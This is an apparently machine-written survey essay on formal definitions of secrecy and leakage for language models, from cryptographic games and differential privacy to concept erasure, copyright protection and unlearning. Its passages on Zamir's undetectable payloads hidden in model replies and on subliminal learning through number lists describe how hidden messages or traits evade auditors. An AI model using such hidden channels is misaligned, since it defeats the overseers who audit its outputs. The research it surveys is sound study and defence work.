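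Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon show why the secret's length matters. A program can find a PIN by starting at 0 and adding 1 until the guess matches. For a secret of k bits this may take about 2ᵏ steps, which is infeasible when k is 128. But a four-digit PIN has only about 13.3 bits, and a computer can try all 10,000 possibilities almost instantly. The theorem holds for PINs in general but doesn't protect a four-digit one, which depends on a limit on the number of attempts. Volpano and Smith also found that programs made of several synchronised processes can pass the check and still leak a secret in time proportional to its length.

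Laud objects that this line of work is too restrictive about where programs may use the operations that break noninterference. Laud also objects that a follow-up, Volpano's *Secure Introduction of One-way Functions* (2000), lets the observer learn partial information about the secret, which is the same weakness as in the handkerchief example.

Laud's definition follows semantic security. A program is secure unless a feasible observer who sees its public outputs can answer some yes-or-no question about the secret noticeably better than any feasible observer who doesn't see them. Laud's automatic analysis tracks which sets of variables would expose the secret. If a program publishes an encrypted message, the analysis records that the ciphertext and the key together would reveal the message, and raises an alarm only if both become public. The definition covers programs that fail to finish, but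 it ignores timing and applies only to programs that take their input once and then produce an output.

A chat assistant keeps receiving new messages, so it needs a definition of secrecy that covers continuing interaction. *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference* (Backes and Pfitzmann, 2005) gives one. Information does not flow from a secret user to a public user if the public user cannot distinguish any two ways the secret user might behave, from everything they see over the whole interaction. The definition has an exact form and a form for feasible observers. Backes and Pfitzmann also prove that a designer can establish noninterference for an idealised system with perfect encryption, then replace the ideal parts with real cryptography. The real system inherits the property as long as it correctly simulates the ideal one. By contrast, Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret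 bit showed that careless refinement can destroy secrecy.

### The game for a language model

To adapt the two-message game to a model, replace the messages with two candidate secrets and the ciphertext with a conversation:

1. The observer names two possible secrets, s₀ and s₁.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin and gives the model one of them, keeping everything else in its context the same.
3. The observer sends up to q prompts, choosing each after reading the replies so far.
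4. The observer guesses which secret the model has.

If the secret is a record in the training data, the referee would instead have to train a model on each version of the dataset. Researchers have already run tests resembling this game. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes a two-choice guessing test on stories written by models that hold a secret word. Fairoze and colleagues test whether observers can infer a property of a secret, which is similar to Goldwasser and Micali's f(m).

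An observer with unlimited computing power does best by working out which secret makes the conversation more probable and naming that one. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of conversations is d, this strategy is right with probability ½ + d/2, so the largest possible advantage for a given way of asking is d/2.

Suppose the PIN assistant prints one number and the candidate PINs are 4821 and 7350. The stranger can tell which is the real PIN only if the printed number is one of these two. The distance is 1/9,999, as before, so the stranger guesses correctly about 50.005% of the time.

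Now suppose the stranger asks for a list of 5,000 *distinct* numbers, and the assistant draws them from the 9,999 that are not its PIN. The wrong candidate appears on the list with probability 5,000/9,999, or about one half. If it appears, the stranger knows the answer. Otherwise they still have an even chance of guessing correctly. The distance is about 0.5, so the stranger is right about 75% of the time. If they collect 5,000 independent replies instead, some numbers repeat and the replies include fewer distinct numbers. The distance is then about 0.39, and the stranger is right roughly 70% of the time. After 100,000 independent replies, their success rate is about 99.998%.

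These success rates are high because the stranger has only two candidates. Someone who started with no idea of the PIN and saw the list of 5,000 distinct numbers would have only one chance in 5,000 of guessing the PIN at the first try. The game is a strict test because it lets the observer pick the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart and counts any ability to tell them apart as a failure.

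### What ciphers have and models lack

If each reply has a distance of at most d, whatever the conversation so far, then q replies together have a distance of at most qd. A negligible distance stays negligible when multiplied by any polynomial number of prompts, which is why a cryptographer can tolerate a small leak in each message. The PIN assistant's distance is fixed at 1/9,999 per reply, so the bound reaches 1 after 9,999 replies and is uninformative from then on.

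A designer who wants a cipher to leak less can choose a longer key, but a trained network has no comparable setting. "Polynomial time" and "negligible" describe how quantities behave as a parameter grows. Training produces a single network, for which neither term has any meaning. One could train a series of increasingly large models, but nothing guarantees that the larger ones would leak less.

Cryptographers can instead state everything for one particular key length, which Reyzin calls concrete security. A claim about a model should likewise name the observer, the number of prompts and the largest advantage allowed. For example, one might claim that no observer who sees only text and sends at most 200 prompts can tell any two PINs apart more than 51% of the time. The PIN assistant narrowly meets that standard, even against an observer with unlimited computing power. If the claim allowed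 1,000 prompts, it would be false, because the observer would be right nearly 55% of the time.

Unlike the PIN assistant, a real language model is too complex for exact calculation, and it usually lacks the hardness assumption that supports a cipher. Goldwasser and Micali prove that anyone who breaks their cipher could also distinguish squares from non-squares modulo n. Their guarantee holds only if this problem is hard, but it is a famous problem that Gauss discussed in 1801 and many mathematicians have worked on. If ten attacks on a language model fail, there is normally no proof that a successful eleventh would have to solve a hard problem, so the results cover only those ten attacks and perhaps others like them.

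A cipher uses randomness in exactly the way needed to hide the message, whereas a language model uses it to vary its writing. *Can You Keep a Secret?* notes that current models are not very good at being random, so they cannot hide the traces of a secret with noise.

### A payload that only the key-holder can read

Developers can deliberately add cryptography to a model, and one such construction shows why it matters to specify the observer. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) describes a way to hide a message, the payload, in a language model's ordinary replies. In a demonstration, Llama 2 wrote an email for a student who wanted to ask a professor anonymously to make an exam easier. The text of the email concealed the student's initials.

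The method uses the random choices a model makes as it writes. In a simplified example, suppose the next word is equally likely to be "glad" or "happy". The program uses a secret key to generate a bit that looks random, then compares it with one bit of the payload. It writes "glad" if the two bits match and "happy" if they differ. To anyone without the key, the choice looks like a fair coin toss. Someone with the key can regenerate the first bit and work out the payload bit from the word.

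Real models rarely assign two words equal probability, and Zamir's decoder cannot reconstruct the probabilities because it does not have the prompt. Zamir therefore adds an error-correcting code that adapts as the text is written. A less predictable reply can hold more bits, and one that the model had a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of producing can hold at most about 200. A model that always picks the most probable word cannot carry an undetectable payload. Editing the text afterwards can damage the hidden message.

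Zamir defines undetectability with a game. The observer can consult the original model's probabilities and send prompts to a second source, which produces either ordinary replies or replies with payloads. Without the key, no feasible observer can tell which, even after many prompts chosen one at a time. No feasible observer can tell two payloads apart either, since replies carrying either one look like ordinary replies. The proof relies on pseudorandom functions, which a feasible observer without the key cannot distinguish from truly random ones. The construction therefore has a security parameter (the key length) and a hardness assumption. Both come from the code that selects the words, not from the trained network.

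If the payload is the secret, the construction fails noninterference, because under a fixed key, changing the payload changes which texts appear. It passes the two-secret game against any feasible observer without the key, but fails almost completely against one who has it. An auditor who runs the game on a model's replies can show at best that people in the auditor's position learn little. The model might still be sending a password to an accomplice in every email, and no feasible statistical test of its text would expose this without the key. An auditor who can inspect the code that picks the words has a better chance of detecting it, provided the key or the mechanism is visible there.

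### Observers restricted to certain methods

Machine-learning researchers often restrict observers by the *kind* of prediction they can make rather than by running time. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of allowed predictors. Each predictor reads some data X and assigns probabilities to the possible secrets. Its penalty is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true secret, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Usable information is the amount by which access to X reduces the lowest penalty in the family:

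I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | X)

Here H_V(S) is the lowest penalty without X, and H_V(S | X) is the lowest with it. If V includes every possible function, the difference is Shannon's mutual information, the drop in the entropy of S from seeing X. For one encrypted fair bit and its public key, that is 1 bit, because the ciphertext determines the message. If V includes only feasible predictors, the information is nearly 0. Decrypting the data raises it to 1, so computation can create usable information even though Shannon's mutual information would not increase.

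The most studied family is linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, a method for erasing a concept such as gender from hidden states. They proved that, under a broad class of penalties, linear predictors do no better with hidden states than without them if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the states as little as possible.

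A hidden state can have the same average for every value of the secret and still reveal it. For example, suppose the state is two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the secret is whether they are equal. Both numbers average 0 whether or not they are equal, so the state passes the linear test. But an observer who multiplies them always learns the secret. Even an observer who only adds them can answer "equal" when the sum is 2 and "different" otherwise, and will be right in three cases out of four. Passing the linear test rules out a lower average penalty, which is a weaker guarantee than ruling out an advantage in the guessing game.

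The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may recover a concept that LEACE has hidden from linear predictors and let it influence the text. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method for hiding concepts from nonlinear observers. It changes the hidden states in small steps and tracks how much useful information is lost along with the concept. To protect the concept from every possible observer, a method would have to make the entire distribution of hidden states the same for each value of the concept, which is noninterference applied to that layer.

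## Why "the observer learns nothing about X" cannot be the standard

In 1977, five years before Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar goal for official statistics. The goal was that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. The corresponding goal for a model, and a natural reading of "does not reveal X", is that talking to it teaches an observer nothing about X that they could not have learned elsewhere. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that a database cannot meet Dalenius's goal if it is useful and its users may already know other things. Dwork and Naor give a fuller version of the proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010).

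### A height, a lottery number and a PIN

In Dwork's example, exact heights are sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An observer who knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her exact height by looking up the Lithuanian average. This works even if the database has no record of her, so deleting her record would not help.

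The argument assumes that the output is useful, meaning that people can reliably learn things from it that they could not have predicted. It also assumes that the observer may have any side information and that there is a secret the output alone does not reveal. Dwork and Naor show how to construct side information that is also harmless on its own but exposes the secret when combined with the output.

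The useful information can serve as a cipher key. Suppose an assistant announces the result of a lottery, a random four-digit number, and tonight's result is 6152. Before the announcement, someone who knows both the result and the PIN, 4821, adds them to get 10973, drops the leading 1 and gives 0973 to a stranger. To the stranger, every PIN is still equally likely, since each one fits 0973 with exactly one lottery result. Once the assistant announces 6152, the stranger can restore the leading 1, subtract 6152 and get the PIN, even if the assistant never had it.

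Useful answers are rarely as random as a lottery, so the general proof uses a randomness extractor, a procedure that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost uniformly random. Dwork and Naor measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value. If the secret takes n bits to write down, the useful answers need 3n bits of min-entropy, plus an allowance for the extractor's error. With the right side information,

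Pr[success with the output] − Pr[success without it] ≥ 1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2⁻ⁿ)

Here γ is the chance that the database holds no secret of that length, μ is the best chance of naming the secret from the output without side information, and ε is the extractor's error.

A four-digit PIN takes 14 bits. An error of one in 1,000 needs an allowance of 20 bits, so 62 bits of min-entropy are enough. For example, the database could answer 62 yes-or-no questions whose answers the observer could otherwise guess only by tossing a coin. With those answers and the side information, the observer always finds the PIN. With the side information alone, the observer succeeds at most about 0.12% of the time. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent the attack if they stay roughly correct, because a fuzzy extractor recovers the same string from slightly different versions of its input.

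Dwork and Naor concede that their observer is "arguably contrived". Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, reach a similar conclusion without a helper who prepares a hint, using only the observer's beliefs about how the data was generated. Suppose that, whichever of k possible databases a system holds, its output identifies that database with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose also that an observer thinks the k databases are equally likely and that each goes with a different answer to a sensitive question with k possible answers. The output raises this observer's chance of answering correctly from 1/k to at least 1 − ε.

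With k = 2, the system need only reveal whether a town had many flu cases or few. If an observer starts at even odds on whether a certain resident had flu, but is convinced that the resident had it if and only if there were many cases, the output makes the observer nearly certain. Protecting the resident against every possible belief would require the system to give nearly the same output for *every* pair of databases, so it could not report on flu at all.

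### What a useful assistant would have to withhold

A language model can answer far more questions than a table of average heights, so it can reveal far more facts that somebody might have linked to a secret. Suppose the stranger has overheard that the PIN is the founding year of Cambridge's oldest college, written backwards. They ask the assistant about Peterhouse, learn that it was founded in 1284, and reverse the digits to get the PIN.

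The assistant satisfies noninterference here because it would give the same year whatever the PIN was. Halpern and O'Neill's proof that noninterference protects a secret user's strategy assumes that the observer considers that strategy independent of their own. That assumption does not cover a link of this kind. To meet Dalenius's goal, the assistant would have to say nothing about Peterhouse or any other fact that someone might have connected with the PIN.

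Encryption avoids the impossibility result because its output need not be useful to the observer. A public database cannot avoid it this way because, as Dwork points out, its user and its adversary are the same person. A designer can instead limit what the observer is assumed to know, by listing the side information and beliefs that the guarantee covers, but the guarantee then fails against anyone who knows more. Limiting the observer's computing power does not help. Dwork and Naor note that their attack takes little computation whenever the secret is easy to find in the database, and the lottery attack takes one subtraction.

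Differential privacy accepts all three premises and gives up the goal, bounding only how much one person's participation can change the output. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a statement by Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues whose ten signatories include Dwork and Naor, defends this choice. If a study links smoking to cancer, an insurer learns something about every known smoker, including those who did not take part, and the only way to prevent that would be to forbid the study. This argument is convincing when the secret is about a person and the published fact is general. It offers little to a developer who wants a model not to reveal how to make a weapon, because that secret is itself a general fact.

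### Leaving out every document that states X

Even if a developer tries to avoid these difficulties by removing every document that states X from the training data, the model may still infer X from what remains. *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper, tested whether a model could do this. Its motivating example is a dangerous fact about pathogens that a model might piece together from descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

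One experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave five large cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". GPT-3.5 was then fine-tuned (trained further) on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. All the known places were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error. No single statement identified the city. An exact distance from one known place leaves a circle of possible positions, a second usually narrows these to two points, and a third normally shows which of the two is correct.

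The fine-tuned models could often name the country, the city and a typical local food without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. They consistently beat a baseline that measured how often the right answer for one city would come up for another. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the cities during training. Other models learned the bias of a coin from individual tosses, or the definition of a function from input-output pairs.

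These models were already old in 2025, and the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed entirely on some functions, though GPT-4 did better on every task that tested both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the work to models that use facts stated in earlier training to interpret later examples. It also discusses evidence that models absorb more from sources that other training data has shown to be reliable. A document can therefore contribute to X by making another document more credible.

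As with the contaminated town water, a comparison detects this leak only if it lets the evidence (here, the distances) change along with the secret. No documents named the city, so deleting documents that name it would not prevent the leak.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In the city data, a person with a map could find the secret. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up another model's preference from data where a reader would find no trace of it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without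 the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in at most 50.4% with its usual opening instruction, and in up to 97.9% when it was both trained and tested with an instruction that it was ChatGPT. But students trained with the ChatGPT instruction and tested with Qwen's own mentioned wolves at most 1% of the time. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA.

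*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found otherwise in Pythia, a family of small open models. Preferences passed to students even when all the weights were trainable. They also passed, more weakly, between models with different initial random weights or different architectures. In the table, a student counts as a success if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

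| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers still dispute how the numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher turns its biases into numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, which only a student with the same starting weights can reverse. That would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier work. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it used each number, these kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in the OLMo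 models. At least in Pythia, then, a statistician could measure much of the signal, although it would not be recognizable as a preference for elephants.

Data that doesn't come from a teacher can have the same effect. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how training on each number would shift a model's favourite animal, then skipped some numbers during training. This changed which animal the models named. The information was entirely in which numbers were skipped. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains on syllables or numbers it invents and receives only scores from a judge model that prefers one animal. The student's preference still shifts towards that animal.

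Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. The student saw only word lists and ordinary answers, with all digits removed, yet its predictions explained 38% of the variation in that network's outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92%, and a straight-line fit to the network's own data explained 27%.

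For the random network, the result depended on the student's kind of access. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens explained 38% of the variation. A student that learned only from the teacher's text explained none of it, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers.

Unlike a rule about documents that mention X, noninterference can catch this, because changing the teacher's favourite animal changes the distribution of its number lists. But to apply it, a developer has to know where the lists came from, and nothing in them would prompt anyone to ask.

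### Secrets that could not have been otherwise

Noninterference compares worlds that differ in the secret. This comparison is easy for the random network, because Dubiński and colleagues could draw new weights, and did so twice. But it is unclear what a developer should compare when the secret is a law of chemistry.

A theorem is the extreme case because it is true in every possible world, so its truth has probability 1 and entropy −log₂ 1 = 0. Shannon's condition then requires only that this probability stay at 1, which it does whatever the model prints. By this definition, a model that writes out the proof on request has perfect secrecy. It also satisfies noninterference, because the secret has no second value to compare.

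Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models*, defines secrecy by what the other parties know. A fact is a secret of its owner if the owner knows it, the model of the situation designates it as secret, and every other agent must consider possible some world in which it is false. One of Wang's examples has nine worlds. The owner knows which row of this grid is the real one, and the observer knows only the column:

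| | Observer in state 1 | Observer in state 2 | Observer in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in state A | true | true | true |
| Owner in state B | true | false | false |
| Owner in state C | false | false | false |

An owner in state A knows the fact, because it is true in every cell of that row. The observer never knows it, because every column contains a "false". For a theorem, every cell would be "true" and the condition would fail. Under Wang's rules, every agent knows every theorem, an idealisation that logicians call logical omniscience. A theorem can therefore never be a secret under Wang's definition, nor can it ever leak under Shannon's.

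In this logic, only true statements can be secrets, so an observer who knew that "the company is planning layoffs" was a secret would know that layoffs were coming. Wang proves that other agents therefore never know that a statement of ordinary fact is secret. An assistant that declines to discuss layoffs only when the company is planning some breaks this condition if the observer knows that it does this, because the refusal then reveals the plan.

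The condition also covers everything the observer knows, from any source, so a developer can't guarantee it for a fact that is in the newspapers, whatever the model outputs. And the condition is as coarse as Sutherland's nondeducibility.

One reply to the problem of theorems is to *model the observer's uncertainty*. A student who has never seen a proof of a theorem may give the theorem a 50% chance of being true, which is one bit of entropy, and an analyst can ask how much a model's answers change that probability. Information censorship, a proposed standard for harmful knowledge, uses an observer's beliefs in this way. But probability theory requires a theorem to have probability 1, so the student's beliefs break its rules and the analyst needs a weaker theory. Using Bayes' theorem would also require knowing how likely the model's answer is if the theorem is false, and nobody can run the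 model in such a world. The result also depends on the observer, since a specialist may learn nothing from an answer that teaches a student a great deal.

Another reply is to *bound the observer's computation*. In Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, the published number n mathematically determines its prime factors, but they remain secret because, as far as anyone knows, finding them takes too long. Similarly, a model would keep X secret if it did not help any observer with feasible computing time to produce X.

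This causes a problem for a single fixed theorem, because there is always a fast program that prints the proof. A feasible observer who needs no help therefore exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to write that program. Cryptographers avoid the problem by generating a new n for each key, so that no one program can have all the answers built in. Their guarantee covers a large family of problems but does not cover any one particular fact. In chemistry, the observer often lacks an experiment, so the bound would have to cover laboratories and money as well as computers.

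The remaining option is to *vary the source and not the fact*. The law of chemistry stays the same, and we compare the model with one trained without the documents that teach that law. This comparison makes sense for theorems, laws and skills, and researchers can actually train both models. But passing the test does not limit what the observer learns. If the second model works out X from other documents, as GPT-3.5 worked out the cities, the two models may behave alike and pass the test even though both explain X to anyone who asks. Somebody also has to decide which documents teach X, and the number lists show that reading the documents is not a reliable way to decide.

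## Comparing with a model that never had the secret

A developer who cannot promise that an observer will learn nothing about a secret can still promise that the released model will behave almost like a comparison model built without the secret. An observer could then learn from the comparison model nearly everything they learn from the released one. To make the promise exact, the developer has to specify what the comparison model was trained on and how closely the two models must match.

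### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two runs of a random procedure M on datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every such pair, in either order, and every set of outputs O. When δ is 0, which is called pure differential privacy, changing one record can multiply or divide the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is 1 when ε is 0, about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8. A positive δ lets a probability exceed the limit by a small fixed amount, such as one in a million.

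If M is a training procedure, its output is the whole network, so the guarantee covers an observer who has the weights. Querying the network more times cannot weaken the guarantee, because someone with the weights could generate all the replies themselves.

Suppose one record contains a PIN, and the observer considers all 10,000 PINs equally likely. An output favours one PIN most strongly if it is e^ε times as probable with that PIN as with each of the other 9,999. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's probability for that PIN can then rise to at most

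e^ε / (e^ε + 9,999)

This is about 0.00027 when ε is 1, less than three times the starting value of 0.0001. It is about 0.23 when ε is 8 and 0.69 when ε is 10. These are upper bounds, and a real training run may stay far below them.

How confidently an observer can identify a secret depends as much on the number of candidates as on ε. When ε is 8, the probability an observer assigns to any candidate for a random 128-bit key stays below one in 10³⁵. For a yes-or-no secret that starts at even odds, the probability can reach 0.73 when ε is 1 and more than 0.999 when ε is 8.

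The same inequality also applies to a secret in a model's context, with M as the procedure that produces the reply. The PIN assistant never prints its own PIN, and multiplying a probability of 0 by e^ε still gives 0, so for every finite ε, δ must be at least 1/9,999 for each number printed. With that δ, ε can be 0. Over 10,000 numbers, the chance that 4821 appears at least once is 0 if it is the PIN and about 63% otherwise, so δ must be at least 0.63. By this measure, an assistant that printed its PIN half as often as any other number would do better than one that never printed it, with an ε of about 0.69 per number and a δ of 0.

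DP-SGD is the standard way to train a network with differential privacy. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would adjust the weights (its gradient), and applies the average. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to the total, so no single example can move the weights far and the noise hides most of its effect. Other systems add noise while the model generates text, which does not protect the weights. Both methods make the model less accurate, and much of the research on secrets tries to protect them with less noise.

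### Protecting the secret instead of the record

Differential privacy protects everything in a record, even the fact that the record exists, which can be more than a developer needs. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) argue in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that if a customer types a social security number into a chat, the developer has to hide the number but not the fact that somebody typed one.

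They therefore define a training procedure as (ε, δ)-confidential for a secret x if it satisfies the inequality above when D contains x in one of its documents and D′ has a mask in place of x. A program that masks every secret before training achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0. Masking alone would not provide differential privacy, because the rest of each document still affects the model.

Comparing each model with the masked model gives a weaker guarantee about two possible PINs than comparing the models trained with those PINs directly. Even if the bound holds in both directions, the two models can each be within a factor of e^ε of the masked model and still differ from each other by a factor of e^(2ε). The ceiling on the observer's probability therefore rises from 0.00027 to 0.00074 when ε is 1, and from 0.23 to 0.999 when ε is 8.

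No detector finds every secret, so Zhao and colleagues combine three safeguards in a method they call confidentially redacted training. They mask repeated sentences from the second occurrence onward, along with anything a detector recognises as sensitive. A second, more cautious detector then picks out documents that might still contain a secret. They train the model on those documents with DP-SGD and on the rest in the ordinary way.

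If the first detector misses a fraction γ of the secrets, the method reduces ε to

log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

and multiplies δ by γ. With ε at 1 and a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives about 0.16. Zhao and colleagues report 0.12, because they hold δ fixed and can trade its reduction for a smaller ε. This is an average over secrets that the detector may or may not catch. A secret that it has already missed gets only the original ε of 1.

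The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 and an older type of network, using one set of human-written dialogues and one simulated set. They planted ten sentences of the form "My ID is" followed by a random six-digit number, each repeated 20 times, and ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the trained model gave them. The planted numbers ranked no higher than expected by chance, and GPT-2 predicted text almost as well as after ordinary training. Redaction followed by ordinary training protected the numbers only if the detector missed nothing. The test favored the method in one respect, because the planted sentences were exact copies, which the first step removes. A secret that 20 people had each worded differently would be harder to protect.

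*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) considers a trading company that wants to train a code-completion model on its own code without revealing one team's algorithms to another. Its definition starts from a list of secrets, a record of which examples contain which secrets, and a rule for deciding whether two versions of an example differ only in a given secret. The paper treats the list and the record as public, so its definition does not protect the existence of a secret.

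For each secret, the company chooses two probabilities, p and r. An observer who initially gives no candidate value a probability above p must not be able to name the true value with probability above r, however they examine the trained model. The company can therefore protect a trading strategy more strictly than a file-handling tool.

Limiting only the chance of naming the whole secret leaves a gap. Suppose the secret is a PIN, p is 1/10,000 and r is 1/100. A model that always revealed the first two digits would satisfy the definition, because the observer would still have to guess the other two. Goldwasser and Micali's poker players would object to that. The method that Ganesh and colleagues use to meet the definition would not permit such a clean leak, because it adds noise throughout training. They prove that the observer's success rate stays at or below r if, for any two values of the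 secret, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the resulting models is at most

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

For this PIN the limit is about 0.036.

Secrets that appear in many examples need more noise, and ordinary DP-SGD would apply that noise to everything. Ganesh and colleagues give each example a weight between 0 and 1. They maximize the total weight while capping the combined weight of the examples that contain each secret. Training then samples examples in proportion to their weights and adds the least noise that protects every secret to its chosen level.

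To test the weighting, they fine-tuned a very small language model on 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers and treated 100,000 uncommon words as the secrets. Compared with DP-SGD on the full dataset, the weighting reduced the noise by a factor of about eight and the model's test loss by about 7.5%. But to imitate a bigger training run, they calculated the noise as though the dataset and batches were ten times their actual size. The comparison is still informative, but the trained models did not have the stated protection.

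### Near access-freeness

For a copyrighted book, a few bits of leakage hardly matter, because nobody can reconstruct a chapter from them. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore give the model a budget of k bits. For each protected work C they choose a "safe" model that had no access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

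for every work C, prompt x and output y. If the safe model would produce a certain page with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and k is 20, the released model produces it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰. The same budget gives a PIN no protection. A safe model that guesses at random prints the PIN once in 10,000 tries, so a budget of 13.3 bits already lets the released model print it every time.

Unlike differential privacy, this condition concerns only what the model prints. A network whose weights contained the whole training set could satisfy it.

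Vyas and colleagues show how to build such a model without adding noise. They split the dataset so that each protected work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model that never saw C gives a copy of C a tiny probability, and taking the minimum keeps it tiny. Z(x) equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂, so the budget used on a prompt is at most −log₂(1 − distance), which is one bit when the distance is 0.5.

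But if the two models almost completely disagree, Z(x) is close to 0 and dividing by it can undo the protection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) gives an example in which each half-model has a lookup table that lists its training works under short descriptions of their ideas. Given a description of a work c that contains none of its protected wording, the model that has c prints it with certainty. The other model gives c a tiny probability and spreads the rest over other texts. Only c has a positive probability under both models, so after rescaling the combined model always prints c.

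Requiring the same k for every prompt rules out this example, but a user can still copy texts by asking many questions. Cohen proves that for any k above 0, there is a k-near access-free model from which a user can recover the entire training set word for word, with probability above 99%. When k is below 1, the model answers prompt j with a random bit that is slightly more likely to match the j-th bit of the training data. The safe model answers with 0 or 1 at equal odds. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user then needs about 2,000 replies to identify the bit with an error rate below one in 1,000, and about 28,000 replies for a PIN stored as 14 bits.

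A definition that such a model satisfies cannot guarantee much, even though nobody would train such a model by accident. Cohen also discusses an experiment with image generators that used a variant of one of Vyas and colleagues' constructions. Prompting repeatedly with the original caption and keeping the closest match raised the rate of copying from 0.40% to 13.64%.

Cohen's alternative, clean-room protection, covers the whole interaction between a person and a model. The name comes from reverse engineering, where engineers rebuild a product from its specification without seeing the original. For each protected work c, the definition uses a hypothetical setting in which the same person has a model trained without c or anything derived from it. The person is β-blameless if, in every such setting, their chance of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any protected work that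 the data never drew on, is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless person copies with probability at most κ when using the real model.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if at most one item in the dataset derives from each protected work. If the dataset draws on N protected works, the guarantee holds with

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

Cohen's rough suggestion for β is 2⁻⁵⁰. With a million works, an ε of 8 and a δ of 0, κ is about three in a million. A δ of one in 100 million would raise κ to about 1%.

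This approach handles side information sensibly. The stranger who had overheard that the PIN was Peterhouse's founding year written backwards could have worked out the PIN with the clean-room model too, so they were not blameless and the guarantee does not cover them. However, nobody can check whether a person is blameless, not even that person. Cohen also considers both differential privacy and a suitable dataset infeasible for pretraining large models, though more realistic for fine-tuning.

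### Deleting a secret after training

Machine unlearning applies the comparison to a model that has already learned the secret. European and Californian privacy laws let people ask companies to delete their data, and retraining a large model for each request would be expensive. Given a training set D and a set F of records to forget, an unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-close to retraining if

Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(D without F) ∈ O] + δ

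and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped.

This does not require the model to fail on questions about F. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrained model may still answer correctly because it has learned the same thing elsewhere. Many tests nevertheless count wrong answers and refusals as successful forgetting, a practice that *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) criticizes. A model that refuses every question about a deleted person does well on such tests, although a retrained model would answer some and guess at others. An observer who notices the difference may infer from the refusals that somebody asked for a deletion.

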